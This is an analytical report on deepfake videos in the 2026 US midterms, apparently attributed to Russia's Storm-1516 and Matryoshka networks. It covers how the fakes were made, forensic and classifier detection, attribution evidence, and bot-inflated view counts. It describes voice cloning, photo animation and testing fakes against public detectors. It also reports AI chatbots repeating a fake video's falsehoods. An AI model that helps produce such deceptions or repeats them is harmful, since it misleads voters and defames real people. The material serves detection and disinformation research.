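"It's my name, it's my reputation," Akbik told the Associated Press about the fake video, which made a false allegation of assault in her name. She also objected that the clip used her to hurt Brown. Viewers who didn't realize it was fake might think she had been assaulted or had lied to smear her former employer. She called the video "so damaging" and said it showed why Congress should regulate "AI slop on the internet".

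The former legislative fellow fared worse in one respect, because the artificial voice uses her full name in a crude description of a physical assault. Vrsansky, the Cleveland anchor, is used to being on screen, but the makers took her face and opening words to introduce a story she never reported.

Corrections can further expose private people. A fact-checker debunking the Talarico video has to explain that the real Zyon Lewis denies it, and Lead Stories put his name in its headline. The articles clear Talarico and establish that Lewis did nothing wrong, but someone who searches for Lewis in future may still find his name linked to a crime that Storm-1516 invented, alongside his denial.

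## How the videos were made and what forensic tests can show

The celebrity clips and doctored newscasts are real footage with artificial speech added. The Talarico videos probably contain no real footage, only a face that software generated, perhaps from a few photographs. A test that exposes one kind of fake can miss the other, so anyone checking a suspicious video needs to consider both.

### Two kinds of fake

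A forger who wants to put new words over real footage needs a video of the person talking and a sample of their voice. Voice-cloning software picks out the features that make the voice recognisable, such as its pitch, accent and rhythm, and uses them to produce new speech, usually from a typed script. The forger then swaps the soundtrack, but the speaker's lips still form the original words. Some forgers fix this with another program that redraws the mouth in each frame to fit the new sounds. Others cut to different pictures before viewers notice the mismatch.

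Animating a photograph requires no video of the person. A program trained on many recordings of people talking can turn a still portrait into a video in which the face blinks and moves its lips in time with a soundtrack, which can be a cloned voice or any other artificial one. The method suits a target who has pictures on social media but has never appeared on television.

Veltman (2026) reports in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* that deepfakes of late-night television hosts such as Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart are easier to create than other kinds. One likely reason is that hosts regularly face the camera for minutes at a time, with good sound. The makers of the Talarico videos, by contrast, may have had no recording of Zyon Lewis, the former pupil they impersonated.

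### Where the celebrity footage came from

The Insider, which had links to the original posts, wrote that the celebrity clips use footage of the actors. Lautman also describes real footage with altered audio, and Shalev, who quotes Lautman, adds that the makers cloned Sarah Jessica Parker's voice. Some press reports instead give the impression that AI produced the clips from scratch. Meduza, for example, describes them as "AI-generated videos featuring deepfakes of celebrities".

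The firmest evidence comes from three clips that an X account posted on 18 September, which appear to show Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris and Sean Astin. Lead Stories found matching videos on the actors' Cameo pages. Harris wears a black turtleneck, black hat and glasses in both versions of her video, and Milano has the same red glasses on her head in both of hers. None of the actors mentions the "All Democrats Are Criminals" campaign in the originals. In the fake Harris video, a voice like hers says she is working on a Netflix project called "The Party of Sodom", about dark conspiracy theories involving Democrats. The Internet Movie Database lists no such title.

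The makers of those clips replaced the sound and added captions, extra pictures and the logo of *The New York Times*. Three matches are too few to prove that every celebrity clip was made this way, but they fit The Insider's description of the first sixteen. Meduza's wording is imprecise but not wrong, because people often call a video AI-generated when only the voice is artificial. None of these reports mentions changes to the actors' lip movements. The extra pictures would have made such changes less necessary, since viewers cannot compare lips with sound while the actor is off screen.

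Cameo messages suit this kind of fake because the celebrity usually sits alone, close to the camera, and talks straight to the viewer, so one recording supplies both the picture and a clean sample of the voice. The propagandists behind the 2023 Moldovan video apparently ordered a message, but the makers of the 2026 clips could take one that was already online.

### Cruder fakes

Some of the anti-Democratic videos that circulated in September needed less technology. On 22 September an X account posted three clips with the logos of ABC News, CNN and CBS, in the style of Matryoshka's counterfeit news reports. Lead Stories' *ABC, CNN and CBS Did NOT Report That Fred Durst, Krist Novoselic* (2026) describes how they differ. In the ABC clip, an artificial narrator falsely reports that Fred Durst, the singer of the rock band Limp Bizkit, called Democratic supporters idiots. The CNN clip has no narration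 and uses captions over a slideshow to tell an invented story about a quarrel between two former members of Nirvana.

All three videos end with the same statement about what Americans would be electing in November, which suggests that the makers worked from a template. With a template, they would need only a new name, some pictures and a few invented sentences for each video.

An even simpler fake reused a genuine *Vanity Fair* video of the singer Billie Eilish. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Washington Post Captions Added to Real Vanity Fair Video* (2026), the fake's makers added captions, falsely attributed to *The Washington Post*, claiming that she had received $120 million from the Democratic Party. If they changed nothing else, a detector of AI-generated speech or images would correctly find none, even though the video is fake.

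### Finding the original

Fact-checkers can often expose doctored footage by finding the video it came from. They search for matching frames, or look through a broadcaster's archive and the supposed speaker's own accounts. Once they publish both versions, readers can compare them without relying on software or an expert.

Cleveland 19 posted the original of the false report about Sherrod Brown on its YouTube channel five days before the fake appeared, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026). Matching videos do not by themselves show which came first, so the dates are needed to establish the order.

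This method works much less well on the Talarico videos. If the makers animated photographs, there is no earlier recording to find, and a fact-checker could at best find the original picture. Lewis suspected that they had used his Facebook photographs, but Lead Stories did not match any particular photograph to the videos. It relied on his denial, visible flaws and an automated test.

### Lips, eyes and voice

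Lead Stories noted that the man's lips and face do not fully match the sound, his blinking and expressions look artificial, and his voice is monotone. His body and the background also stay unusually still.

That stillness may be a sign of an animated photograph. A photograph doesn't show how a person shifts in a chair or how the light behind them changes, so a simple animation program may move the face and leave the rest almost frozen. Storm-1516 has made many of its videos by filming an actor and swapping in another person's face, which would normally produce more movement. The stillness is weak evidence at best, because other kinds of AI video can look stiff too.

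Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A poor connection can put lips out of sync with sound, and a frightened witness may sit still and speak flatly. A checker who already suspects a fake is also likely to find more flaws. Several flaws together are stronger evidence than one, and they are most useful alongside independent evidence, such as Lewis's statement that he was not the man in the videos.

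Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, examined the Talarico and Brown videos separately and told the Associated Press that the makers of both had probably used AI to generate or manipulate them. He judged the Talarico video likely AI-generated and called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake". That description fits the other evidence, since the makers of the Brown video had a real newscast and needed only a new voice. It refers to how they made the video and doesn't measure how convincing it was to Ohio voters.

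### The classifier scores

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Developers build one that detects AI content by training it on many real and artificial examples. When someone uploads a new file, the program compares the file's patterns with those examples and returns a score. Lead Stories used a tool from Hive Moderation, which can score pictures and speech separately.

| Video | Part scored | Likelihood of AI, according to Hive |
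|---|---|---|
| First Talarico video | Pictures | 99.1% |
| Second Talarico video | Pictures | 99.8% |
| Brown newscast | Speech, in a nine-second extract | 88.4% |
| Jackson newscast | Speech | 99.1% |
| Jackson newscast | Pictures | 12.3% |
| Durst news report | Speech | 97.9% |

In Lead Stories' test of the fake WABI-TV 5 report about Troy Jackson, the speech scored 99.1% and the pictures only 12.3%. That is roughly what one would expect if the makers laid an artificial voice over a genuine broadcast. Someone who checked only the pictures might have concluded that the report was real, but the station's denial confirmed that it was fake.

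The Brown clip's lower score, 88.4%, may reflect which part of the video was tested. Lead Stories used nine seconds from the start, where the anchor's opening words match those in the real broadcast. If the makers kept her own voice for those words, the sample mixed real and artificial speech, which could have lowered the score. The lower score does not mean that part of the accusation might be genuine, and the original newscast is much better evidence than the score.

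The two Talarico scores are also weaker evidence together than they seem. The videos show the same supposed man, and their makers probably used the same software for both. If something about that software's output, or about the way X processed the files, caused Hive to misjudge one video, it would probably have caused the same error on the other. The second score therefore adds little independent evidence, and Farid's separate analysis adds more.

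### What a score of 99% means

A score of 99.1% means a 99.1% chance that the video is fake only if about 99 in 100 videos with such a score are AI-generated. That depends partly on how good the classifier is and partly on the base rate, which is how common fakes are among the videos people give it.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-generated videos and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. These figures are invented for the example and are not Hive's error rates. Now suppose someone runs the detector on 10,000 videos picked at random from a social network, of which 100 are AI-generated:

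- The detector flags 95 of the 100 AI-generated videos.
- It also flags 198 of the 9,900 real ones.
- Of the 293 videos it flags, only 95 are AI-generated, or about 32%.

A fact-checker usually tests videos that already look suspicious. If half of 10,000 such videos are AI-generated, the same detector flags 4,750 of the 5,000 fakes and 100 of the 5,000 real videos. About 98% of the flagged videos are now fake, even though the detector is no more accurate.

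The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of fakes flagged ÷ share of real videos flagged)

In the example, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. Odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 1 to 2, and even odds become 47.5 to 1.

The Talarico videos resemble the fact-checker's case. Given Lewis's denials, a flag from even a mediocre detector would leave little doubt that they are fake. The same result for a random video of an unknown person would justify further checks but not a confident verdict.

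A high score for artificial speech doesn't prove that a story is false, since an honest publisher can use an artificial narrator. To establish that the ABC report about Durst was fabricated, Lead Stories searched the network's website and Google News and found no trace of it. Similar searches turned up nothing for the accusations against Talarico, Brown and Jackson.

### New tools and compressed copies

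Detectors tend to do worse on the videos that matter most in an election. Developers can train a classifier only on generators they have samples from, so a forger using a newer program may produce patterns that were not in the training data. Forgers can also run their videos through a public detector and post only those that score low.

Social networks also compress videos to save space, which discards fine detail, including some of the traces a classifier uses. A clip can lose more detail each time someone downloads, crops and reposts it. A checker should therefore test the earliest and sharpest copy available. X removed the original posts of the Talarico and Brown videos, which limited their spread but left later checkers with reposts or archived copies.

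Viewers face similar difficulties. The advice to watch for odd blinking or mismatched lips becomes less useful as generators improve, and it does not help when the pictures are real. Lewis spotted the Talarico fake easily, but unlike a Texas voter watching it on a phone, he knew his own face and voice and knew that the event had not happened.

Asking a chatbot about a video is no substitute for a forensic test, because a chatbot that answers from web pages can repeat a false claim from them without examining the video. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which Jessica Brandt wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations the day before the election, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Talarico video. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, warns that such answers can give an operation more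 credibility than any social media post could.

### The AI tools behind the networks

Matryoshka was using AI well before the American midterms, as the research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech described in their third report on the network, published in 2025. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts nearly 600 separate pieces of false content since September 2024, "often AI-generated or deceptively edited". The operators had used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions and faked the voices of journalists and public figures.

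Most of these tools were available to ordinary users. In *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a *Wired* article on the 2025 research, Gilbert attributes a "content explosion" of pictures, videos, QR codes and fake websites to consumer-grade AI. The celebrity clips of 2026 combined a faked voice and a counterfeit news logo, both familiar from that output, with footage of Hollywood actors.

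Another of the network's targets, the Lithuanian organisation Debunk.org, analysed 339 emails it had received from the operation. In *AI-powered Propaganda Operation “Overload”*, it reports that more than 80% of the visual material was disinformation and that over half was altered or AI-generated. The second figure combines ordinary editing with AI, so it does not show how much the network depends on AI. A good deal of the false material may also have been unaltered, such as real pictures with misleading descriptions.

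AI companies can sometimes see what outside investigators cannot, because they hold records of their users' requests. OpenAI shut down a network of Russian origin that had used ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator, according to The Washington Times's (2025) account of OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The report dates from October 2025, so it cannot cover the midterm videos, and the newspaper's account does not link the network to Matryoshka or Storm-1516. But the case shows that when operators write prompts with one firm's product and make the video with another's, each firm sees only part of the work.

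Forensic tests can show that a video is fake, and sometimes how it was made, but not who made it. A Russian operative, an American prankster and a campaign volunteer could all use the same voice-cloning program and leave the same traces in the audio. Farid said the Talarico video was consistent with earlier disinformation campaigns, but he was referring to its release close to Election Day. The researchers who blamed Russia relied on other evidence, including earlier posts by the accounts that shared the videos.

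## How researchers tied the videos to Russia

Researchers traced the fakes to Russia mainly through the accounts that posted and shared them. They looked for the account that first posted a video, matched it to a network they already knew, then investigated who runs that network and whether its operators work for the Russian state. The public evidence is good for the early steps but weaker for the later ones, especially the link to the Russian state. It is also weaker for Matryoshka than for Storm-1516.

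### From a post to a government

Investigators start with the earliest copy of a video, because most viewers see it on an account that reposted it. The Talarico accusation began on the X account in Zyon Lewis's name. According to NPR, the profile gave its location as the United States, but X warned that the user might be hiding their real location with a virtual private network or a similar service. The warning proves little, because it does not identify a country and many Americans also use such services.

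Networks of accounts leave clearer traces. The accounts may share the same file within minutes of one another, reply to the same people, or have a history of spreading the same false stories. An analyst who has followed a network for years can check whether a new video passed through it. If it did, that shows who distributed the video, but it is weaker evidence of who made it, because a network can spread a clip made by a contractor or a stranger.

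To identify the people behind a network, researchers usually need evidence from inside it, such as leaked files, payment records or a participant who talks. To connect those people to the state, they need evidence of who pays them or approves their work. Intelligence agencies can sometimes start with the operators, by intercepting their messages, but they seldom publish them.

Each step in attributing a post adds doubt, so it matters which step a researcher's stated confidence refers to. In an invented example, an analyst is 95% sure that an account belongs to a network. If it does, the analyst is 90% sure which group runs the network, and if that is right too, 80% sure that the group takes orders from a particular agency. Unless other evidence points to the agency, the analyst should be only about 68% sure that it was behind the post (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80).

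### How Matryoshka's accounts work

VIGINUM found in 2024 that one group of Matryoshka's accounts posts a fake, and a second group soon quotes the post in replies to journalists, fact-checkers and institutions. The accounts in the second group look like members of the public worried about something suspicious they have seen.

This routine also makes the network easier to recognise. An ordinary user might send a doubtful video to a newsroom, but is unlikely to quote a stranger's new post to newsrooms in dozens of countries. The operators also repeatedly send their material to fact-checkers, the people best equipped to study it.

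The Insider reported in September 2026 that the network sets up fake profiles of ordinary people, independent news outlets and think tanks, which publish dozens of posts a day and imitate local ways of speaking. The network also releases identical content on several platforms at the same time. This is useful evidence because unrelated users rarely upload the same obscure file at once, but researchers have to catch it before copies by real users obscure the pattern.

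Antibot4Navalny gave The Insider links to the original posts of the celebrity clips. According to The Insider, the links confirmed that the accounts belonged to Matryoshka, but it did not explain which features of the accounts showed this. It also withheld the links, so readers have to trust Antibot4Navalny, which is anonymous, and the editors who saw its evidence.

Graphika separately concluded that Matryoshka made the September videos. This matters a good deal because Graphika is a company with named analysts and did not have to take Antibot4Navalny's word. But Graphika also judged that the accounts were either fake or repurposed, which makes their history harder to use as evidence. If an operator bought or stole an old account, its earlier posts may be the previous owner's work, and only its behaviour since the takeover is evidence about the operator.

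### The teenager with a gaming PC

Greenfield, the *FrontPage Magazine* columnist, doubted that anyone knew the source of the clips. He argued that AI voice cloning is widely available, so they may have come from Russia but "could just as easily have come out of some teenager's overpowered gaming PC".

He is right about the tools, and if the videos were the only evidence, a teenager would remain a serious possibility.

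The accounts that posted the videos make it hard to defend the claim that a hobbyist could "just as easily" have been behind them. A hobbyist could produce sixteen clips in a weekend, but would then have to get them onto accounts belonging to Matryoshka, a network that was also spreading fakes about French, German and Swedish politicians in the same weeks. Within days, the hobbyist would also have had to produce fake retractions attributed to the MS NOW reporter Brandy Zadrozny, which Shalev reported, and counterfeit news reports about nine Senate candidates. Matryoshka already had the experience and the motive to do all of this.

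The style of the clips is weaker evidence than the accounts, because a copycat could have learned the network's style from press reports. An outsider could also have made some of the clips, including the cloned voices, and Matryoshka's operators could have bought or found them, but the operators would still have run the campaign.

Greenfield's doubts were more reasonable when he wrote them than they are now. His column was online by 12 September, two days before The Insider's article and nine days before Graphika published its findings. At that time, the public evidence was largely an anonymous group's analysis and MS NOW's report on it.

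A month later, news organisations still differed on how firmly to attribute the videos to Matryoshka. AFP's fact-checkers wrote that the videos "appear to be the work of" the network, while Bloomberg presented the attribution as fact, according to The Stochastic Parrot's AI-written comparison of news coverage, *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026). AFP's wording suits the public evidence better. Researchers have matched the accounts and habits of a known network, which makes Matryoshka by far the most likely source, but nobody has published a document or a confession from its operators.

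### The accounts behind the Talarico and Brown videos

Researchers followed the Talarico accusation almost from its first post. According to NPR, Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, flagged as bots the 15 accounts that shared it at once. About 12 hours later, three X accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Other accounts then reshared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists.

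The best evidence linking the videos to Storm-1516 is that researchers had previously seen the three large accounts amplify other stories they attribute to the network. According to MPR News, Linvill found more broadly that the accounts that shared the recent videos accusing Talarico and Sherrod Brown had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material. An account that shares one Russian fabrication may have been fooled, but chance is a poor explanation when several accounts repeatedly share such fabrications soon after they appear.

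The 15 bots are weaker evidence of a Russian link. *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026) describes them as marketing bots. If they repost material for anyone who pays, an American with a grudge against Talarico could have hired them. The same is true in part of the large accounts, one of which had solicited paid partnerships on X.

The anonymous researchers of the Gnida Project, who also blamed Storm-1516 for the Talarico and Brown videos, describe a similar limit on what the accounts can prove. Their *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience* reports that the accounts that spread Storm-1516's stories occasionally promote material associated with Rostec, a Russian state defence conglomerate, and Rybar, a pro-war Russian channel. In January 2026, for example, they circulated a Rybar infographic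 about what Russian drones could reach from Cuba. The group could not tell whether one organisation directs all of this or somebody who manages part of the network works for several clients. Rostec and Rybar are both Russian, so there is more doubt about which client was behind a given post than about whether that client was Russian.

Evidence of payment can tie a video to Russia more firmly than a history of reposts. Gnida Project's *Disinformation update* describes a CNN interview from November 2024 with the man behind an X account called AlfaFox78. He said he had accepted an offer of $100 from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian podcaster known online as "AussieCossack", to post a video. Gnida Project says the material Boikov paid people to post came from Storm-1516. An admission like this identifies a person who wanted the video to spread. The published evidence on the Talarico and Brown videos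 includes nothing comparable.

Several research groups linked the Talarico videos to Russia within a day or two. Shalev reports that Graphika attributed them to Storm-1516 with high confidence on 21 October. Meduza, summarising an NBC News report, says that Clemson and Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, reached the same conclusion. NewsGuard called the video a Russian deepfake in an article that Lead Stories listed alongside its own fact check. A week later, the Associated Press reported Linvill's slightly more cautious judgement that the Talarico and Brown videos were "likely" the work of the same network.

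Their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate discoveries would be, because the groups examined many of the same posts and had similar expectations. Alethea's *Storm-1516*, a profile based on an investigation in October 2025, lists forged whistleblower videos, staged actors and fake news websites as the network's signature tactics. Two months later, Maitland and Lee (2025) of NewsGuard described Storm-1516 as the most prolific of the Russian operations spreading false claims about the war in Ukraine. An analyst who sees an unknown accuser denounce a pro-Ukrainian politician just before an election will naturally think of Storm-1516. That guess will often be right, but it could be wrong if somebody else copied the format.

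The unusually still figure in the Talarico videos may be an animated photograph, whereas Storm-1516 usually uses face-swapped actors. The network could easily have changed its software, so this difference doesn't rule it out, but it does mean that the attribution to Storm-1516 depends more on how the videos spread than on how they look.

Some headlines blurred the distinction between making a video and spreading it. Ravitch's headline for a post about PolitiFact's verdict, for instance, implied that a "Russian bot" had generated the video. The bots that Linvill flagged shared the video, which does not show that they, or the people controlling them, made it. Graphika had "high confidence" that Storm-1516 was responsible, but that does not by itself show that a Russian official ordered the accusation.

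### The Walz accusation of 2024

The accusation against Talarico most closely resembles Storm-1516's false abuse accusation against Tim Walz in October 2024, which also came from a supposed former student. Sellers quotes Linvill as saying of the Talarico version that "the story is recycled," and reports that one video promoting the Walz accusation drew millions of views.

The comparison is useful because the US government publicly blamed Russia for the earlier videos. Michigan Public's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024), an NPR story published days before that year's election, reports that researchers at Clemson and Microsoft linked the Walz accusations to Storm-1516 and that federal officials also attributed them to Russia. Officials have access to intercepted messages and other secret sources, so their agreement adds support that another team studying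 the same posts could not provide.

The resemblance between the stories is weaker evidence than the accounts they share. Newspapers covered the Walz hoax widely, and anyone who remembered it could have rewritten it for another Democrat who used to teach. A copycat would have found it much harder to recruit the accounts that had previously spread Storm-1516's work. Together, the shared plot and the shared accounts make a good case.

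In another fake video, posted on X a few days before the 2024 election, a man claiming to be a Haitian immigrant said he had voted for Kamala Harris in one Georgia county and was about to vote again in another. Linvill suspected Storm-1516 as soon as he saw the video's style and production value. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the next day that Russian influence actors had "manufactured" the video.

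NPR contacted the account that Linvill had identified as the first to share the video on X. The person running it said the video had come from Telegram and they had deleted the post because they were not sure it was accurate. They did not answer further questions, so NPR could not establish how the video had reached them. Linvill says that Storm-1516 had by then begun relying on real people instead of bots and fake accounts to spread its videos. This makes attribution harder, because a real person has their own opinions and audience and may share a Russian fake without knowing where it came from.

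### Who runs Storm-1516

Sources connect the network to three parts of Russia's propaganda system: veterans of a private "troll factory", military intelligence and President Putin's administration.

The troll factory was the Internet Research Agency (IRA) in St Petersburg, whose staff impersonated Americans online during the 2016 campaign. Its creator, Yevgeny Prigozhin, also founded the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021, and Clemson's researchers found connections between that foundation and Storm-1516. "We believe this is IRA 2.0," Linvill told NPR in 2024, adding that it had the same people and ownership. Prigozhin died in 2023, so the link to his organisations does not show who has paid for or directed the work since.

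The evidence for involvement by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, centres on John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow. NewsGuard and *The New York Times* reported that he ran a network of websites disguised as local American news outlets, some of which carried Storm-1516's stories. *The Washington Post* then reported that a European intelligence agency had obtained documents showing that he worked directly with the GRU. Dougan denies working for the Russian government.

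Gnida Project's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* describes the alleged chain of command. According to the *Post*, Dougan and a think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise worked under the guidance of Yuriy Khoroshenky, an officer in the GRU's Unit 29155, which has carried out sabotage abroad. When the US Treasury announced sanctions, it said that a GRU unit had given the think tank and its "U.S.-based facilitators" money and guidance to build an AI server and a network of 100 websites. Gnida Project believes that "facilitators" almost certainly refers to Dougan, although he lives in Moscow.

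The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025 for running a network of fake websites. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* notes that Russia gave him a state medal the same month, ostensibly for his "fight in the information war". The medal suggests that the Russian government was well aware of him, but it doesn't prove that he worked for it.

Neither set of sanctions shows that Dougan was involved in the 2026 videos. Gnida Project found no clear evidence that he had worked on Storm-1516's websites since the start of 2025. It thinks he probably still helps produce content, because his voice was recognisable in the narration of one campaign.

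French officials have focused on the network's purpose. EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, summarizes a report by France's VIGINUM in *storm 1516 the pro russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*. The summary says that at least 20 of Storm-1516's operations aimed to denigrate candidates in national elections or to help parties that suit Moscow. The attacks on Talarico and Brown fit that pattern, but this is modest evidence of Russian involvement, since American opponents of the two candidates also wanted them to lose.

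The link to Putin's administration comes from leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor that produces propaganda for foreign audiences. The files include screenshots of chats that Gnida Project attributes to Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. In one, she passed on a report about "successes in Armenia", where a disinformation campaign claimed that the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, owned a mansion in Marseille. She also passed on a report about a campaign accusing Ukraine's president of corruption. Gnida Project had already attributed both campaigns to Storm-1516.

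The reports recorded millions of views from 17 to 19 "counterparties" who had spread the stories, with a particular focus on how widely the debunks had circulated. Gnida Project concluded that Storm-1516 at least coordinates its work with Zakharova.

Her correspondent used the code name "Edward Bernays", after a pioneer of public relations. The files do not identify "Bernays", but Gnida Project thinks this person is very probably connected to the GRU, because the two also discussed the kind of sabotage in Western countries that other investigators have traced to GRU officers. The group says that the GRU's exact role in Storm-1516 is "not entirely clear".

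The three accounts could all be true. Former troll-factory staff could produce the fakes, the GRU could fund and guide contractors such as Dougan, and Zakharova's office could coordinate the campaigns. Gnida Project's article covers operations in countries such as Armenia, Ukraine and Norway, not the American midterms. It supports the claim that Storm-1516 works with Russian officials, but does not show that any of them approved the Talarico story. Graphika's researchers, who link Storm-1516 to military intelligence, have good grounds for suspecting the GRU, but the published evidence does not rule out the Presidential Administration.

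### Who runs Matryoshka

Much less is public about the people behind Matryoshka. The Insider calls it a Russian operation but names no person, company or agency in charge. Its targets, its hostility to Ukraine's supporters and its use of phrases such as "the Zelensky regime" fit Moscow's interests, but a private group that shared those interests could behave the same way. Leaks and sanctions have given researchers a partial view inside Storm-1516, but the published case against Matryoshka over the celebrity clips includes nothing comparable.

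Meduza's headline says US intelligence holds Russia responsible for the celebrity deepfakes. The two lawmakers it cites described a classified report on Russia's use of AI against candidates, but Meduza quotes neither of them as mentioning Matryoshka or the clips. The agencies may well have evidence about both, but the public evidence traces the celebrity videos only as far as a network that researchers have good reason to call Russian.

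### What Russia has denied

Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, denied on 17 July 2026 that Russia had interfered in American elections. "We reject any accusations, we reject them resolutely," he told reporters, according to *Russia Rejects Accusations of Interference in Electoral Processes in US* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He was responding to a speech the day before in which President Trump had listed Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as threats to the American electoral system. The celebrity clips appeared almost two months later, so Peskov cannot have been denying them. He also said that Moscow had never interfered in other countries' affairs, which contradicts a decade of American intelligence findings.

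Peskov spoke about the midterms again on 2 November, the day before the vote. RIA Novosti, another state agency, reported in *Песков назвал промежуточные выборы в США внутренним делом Америки* (2026) that he called them an internal American matter that Moscow was watching closely. His statement repeats Russia's general position and doesn't address any particular video. Dougan's denial that he works for the Russian government is narrower and predates the 2024 election.

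The Russian Embassy in Washington did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico and Brown videos in late October. The Stochastic Parrot's survey of the coverage, dated 16 October, also found no Russian response to the reports about Matryoshka.

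## How many people saw the videos

A single post of the accusation against James Talarico had more than 1.3 million views, the highest figure that news outlets reported for any of the 2026 fakes. Some of Matryoshka's posts showed up to 200,000 views within an hour. Bots probably supplied most of those views, whereas the Talarico accusation spread through accounts with large followings. Nobody outside X knows how many American voters saw these posts.

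### What X counts as a view

X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether in the main feed, in search results or on a profile. The user does not have to turn on the sound or watch to the end. Someone who scrolls past the same post on a phone and later on a laptop adds two views, and authors add views by looking at their own posts.

A displayed count of 200,000 could therefore come from 200,000 people, or from a few thousand people and a great many automated accounts.

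Engagement is a somewhat better sign of a real audience than views, because it requires someone to act on the post. Bots can also like and repost, but a repost shows which account made it, so researchers can examine that account. X does not publish which accounts viewed a post, so fake views are harder to expose.

### Few reactions, many views

When MS NOW first reported on the celebrity clips in September, the campaign had not gone viral, and "the most popular posts garner just dozens of interactions", according to a passage Greenfield quotes from the report.

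Greenfield used the figure to mock the idea that the clips could tilt the midterms, and wrote that MS NOW had admitted that no one had seen them before. MS NOW made a weaker claim in the passage he quotes. Most people who watch a clip on X never like or share it, so a post with 40 interactions may have had thousands of viewers. He was right, though, that there was no evidence of a mass audience at that stage. MS NOW's finding covers only the first days of the campaign.

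X showed nearly 200,000 views within a day for the fake Jamie Lee Curtis video, which *The New York Times* reported on later that month. Bloomberg examined view counts across Matryoshka's posts more widely and reported on 16 October that Russian operators were "deploying an army of bots to inflate view counts", as quoted by Political Wire.

Bloomberg found that the posts collected tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of views, according to Meduza. Some reached 200,000 views in the first hour and then gained no more. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts. The Curtis video's total fits this pattern, although the *Times* figure does not show how quickly the views arrived.

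Antibot4Navalny, the group that first flagged the clips, made the observation about the first hour, according to a report by the Indian news site Moneycontrol that The Stochastic Parrot cites. Bloomberg's article is therefore not a fully independent check on the group. But this finding requires less trust than the group's attribution of the accounts to Matryoshka, because X displays view counts publicly and anyone with the links could have recorded them every few minutes while the posts were online.

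### Why the pattern looks artificial

A post that people share usually gains views unevenly. The poster's followers see it first and some repost it, and their followers may not open X until the evening or the next morning. Growth slows as the post ages, but a post that has just reached 200,000 people seldom stops gaining views abruptly. If an operator orders a fixed number of views from a bot supplier, the count climbs steeply to that number and stays there.

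The lack of engagement also supports the explanation that the views were automated. If 200,000 people had seen a film star appear to call Democrats paedophiles, some would have shared the clip in delight or disgust, and many would have replied that it was fake. Automated viewers don't like, share or reply to posts unless their operators program them to.

The network's earlier results also make such a large, sudden audience doubtful. Its fake graffiti of April 2024 drew only 720 views, so its accounts had few real followers. The false Times Square billboard video drew far more views that year, but it may have been either a real success or an early use of the same trick.

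A view count can stop rising for reasons other than bots. X may restrict a post or suspend its author, but it is unlikely to have done so repeatedly, about an hour after each post went up. An advertising campaign can also produce a burst of views that ends when the budget runs out. Those viewers would be real people, who also tend to ignore advertisements, so the public view count alone cannot rule this out. But a covert operator who bought advertisements would have to give X payment details and get the clips past its advertising rules, so bots are the more likely explanation.

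Fake views can make a clip look as though many people are already talking about it, even though they cannot change a voter's mind directly. Bloomberg called this an "illusion of popularity" in a subheading that the forum user retort (2026) reposted in *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms*. Users may take the post more seriously, and a journalist may decide to debunk a fake with 200,000 views but not one with 720. Such debunking would serve the network, which has long tried to take up fact-checkers' time.

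The operators may also want to impress whoever pays them. The leaked reports on Storm-1516's campaigns recorded views in the millions, and a contractor has a reason to inflate view counts if its client judges it by them.

### Engagement per thousand views

Dividing engagement by views makes it possible to compare posts of different sizes:

engagement per thousand views = 1,000 × interactions ÷ views

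MS NOW reported in September that suspect posts drew "dozens" of interactions, and the top of Bloomberg's range was 200,000 views. A post with 60 interactions and 200,000 views would have 0.3 interactions per thousand views. The two figures may come from different posts, so this ratio illustrates the scale of the gap and does not measure any one clip.

By comparison, a hypothetical ordinary political post with 300 interactions and 30,000 views has 10 interactions per thousand views. That is about 33 times the rate of the suspect post, even though the ordinary post has far fewer views. These figures are invented, and real rates vary a good deal with the author and the subject.

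The same formula gives a rough idea of how many of the suspect post's views were real. If bots only view and never react, all 60 interactions came from real users. Dividing 60 by the rate at which real users react then gives the number of real views:

| Assumed interactions per thousand real views | Real views implied by 60 interactions | Share of the 200,000 displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,000 | 6% |
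| 10 | 6,000 | 3% |
| 20 | 3,000 | 1.5% |

The estimate of real views depends heavily on the share of viewers assumed to react. All 200,000 views could be real only if just three in every ten thousand people reacted to a shocking video of a famous actor.

The American magazine *Mother Jones* published a similar estimate, according to The Stochastic Parrot's AI-written survey of the coverage. The magazine reported that a post with an inflated count probably reached only a few thousand X users. The survey puts the inflated counts near 200,000 and also mentions an estimate that the real reach was "negligible". The table is not the magazine's own calculation, but it shows that a few thousand is plausible for a post with so little engagement.

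Even a few thousand could overstate how many voters saw the videos. Each time Matryoshka's own accounts quote a post to a newsroom, the quote counts as an interaction. Fact-checkers and researchers also open the links, but the clips were not meant to change their votes. An estimate based on engagement could also be too low if viewers were embarrassed to share a crude attack or did not care enough to reply.

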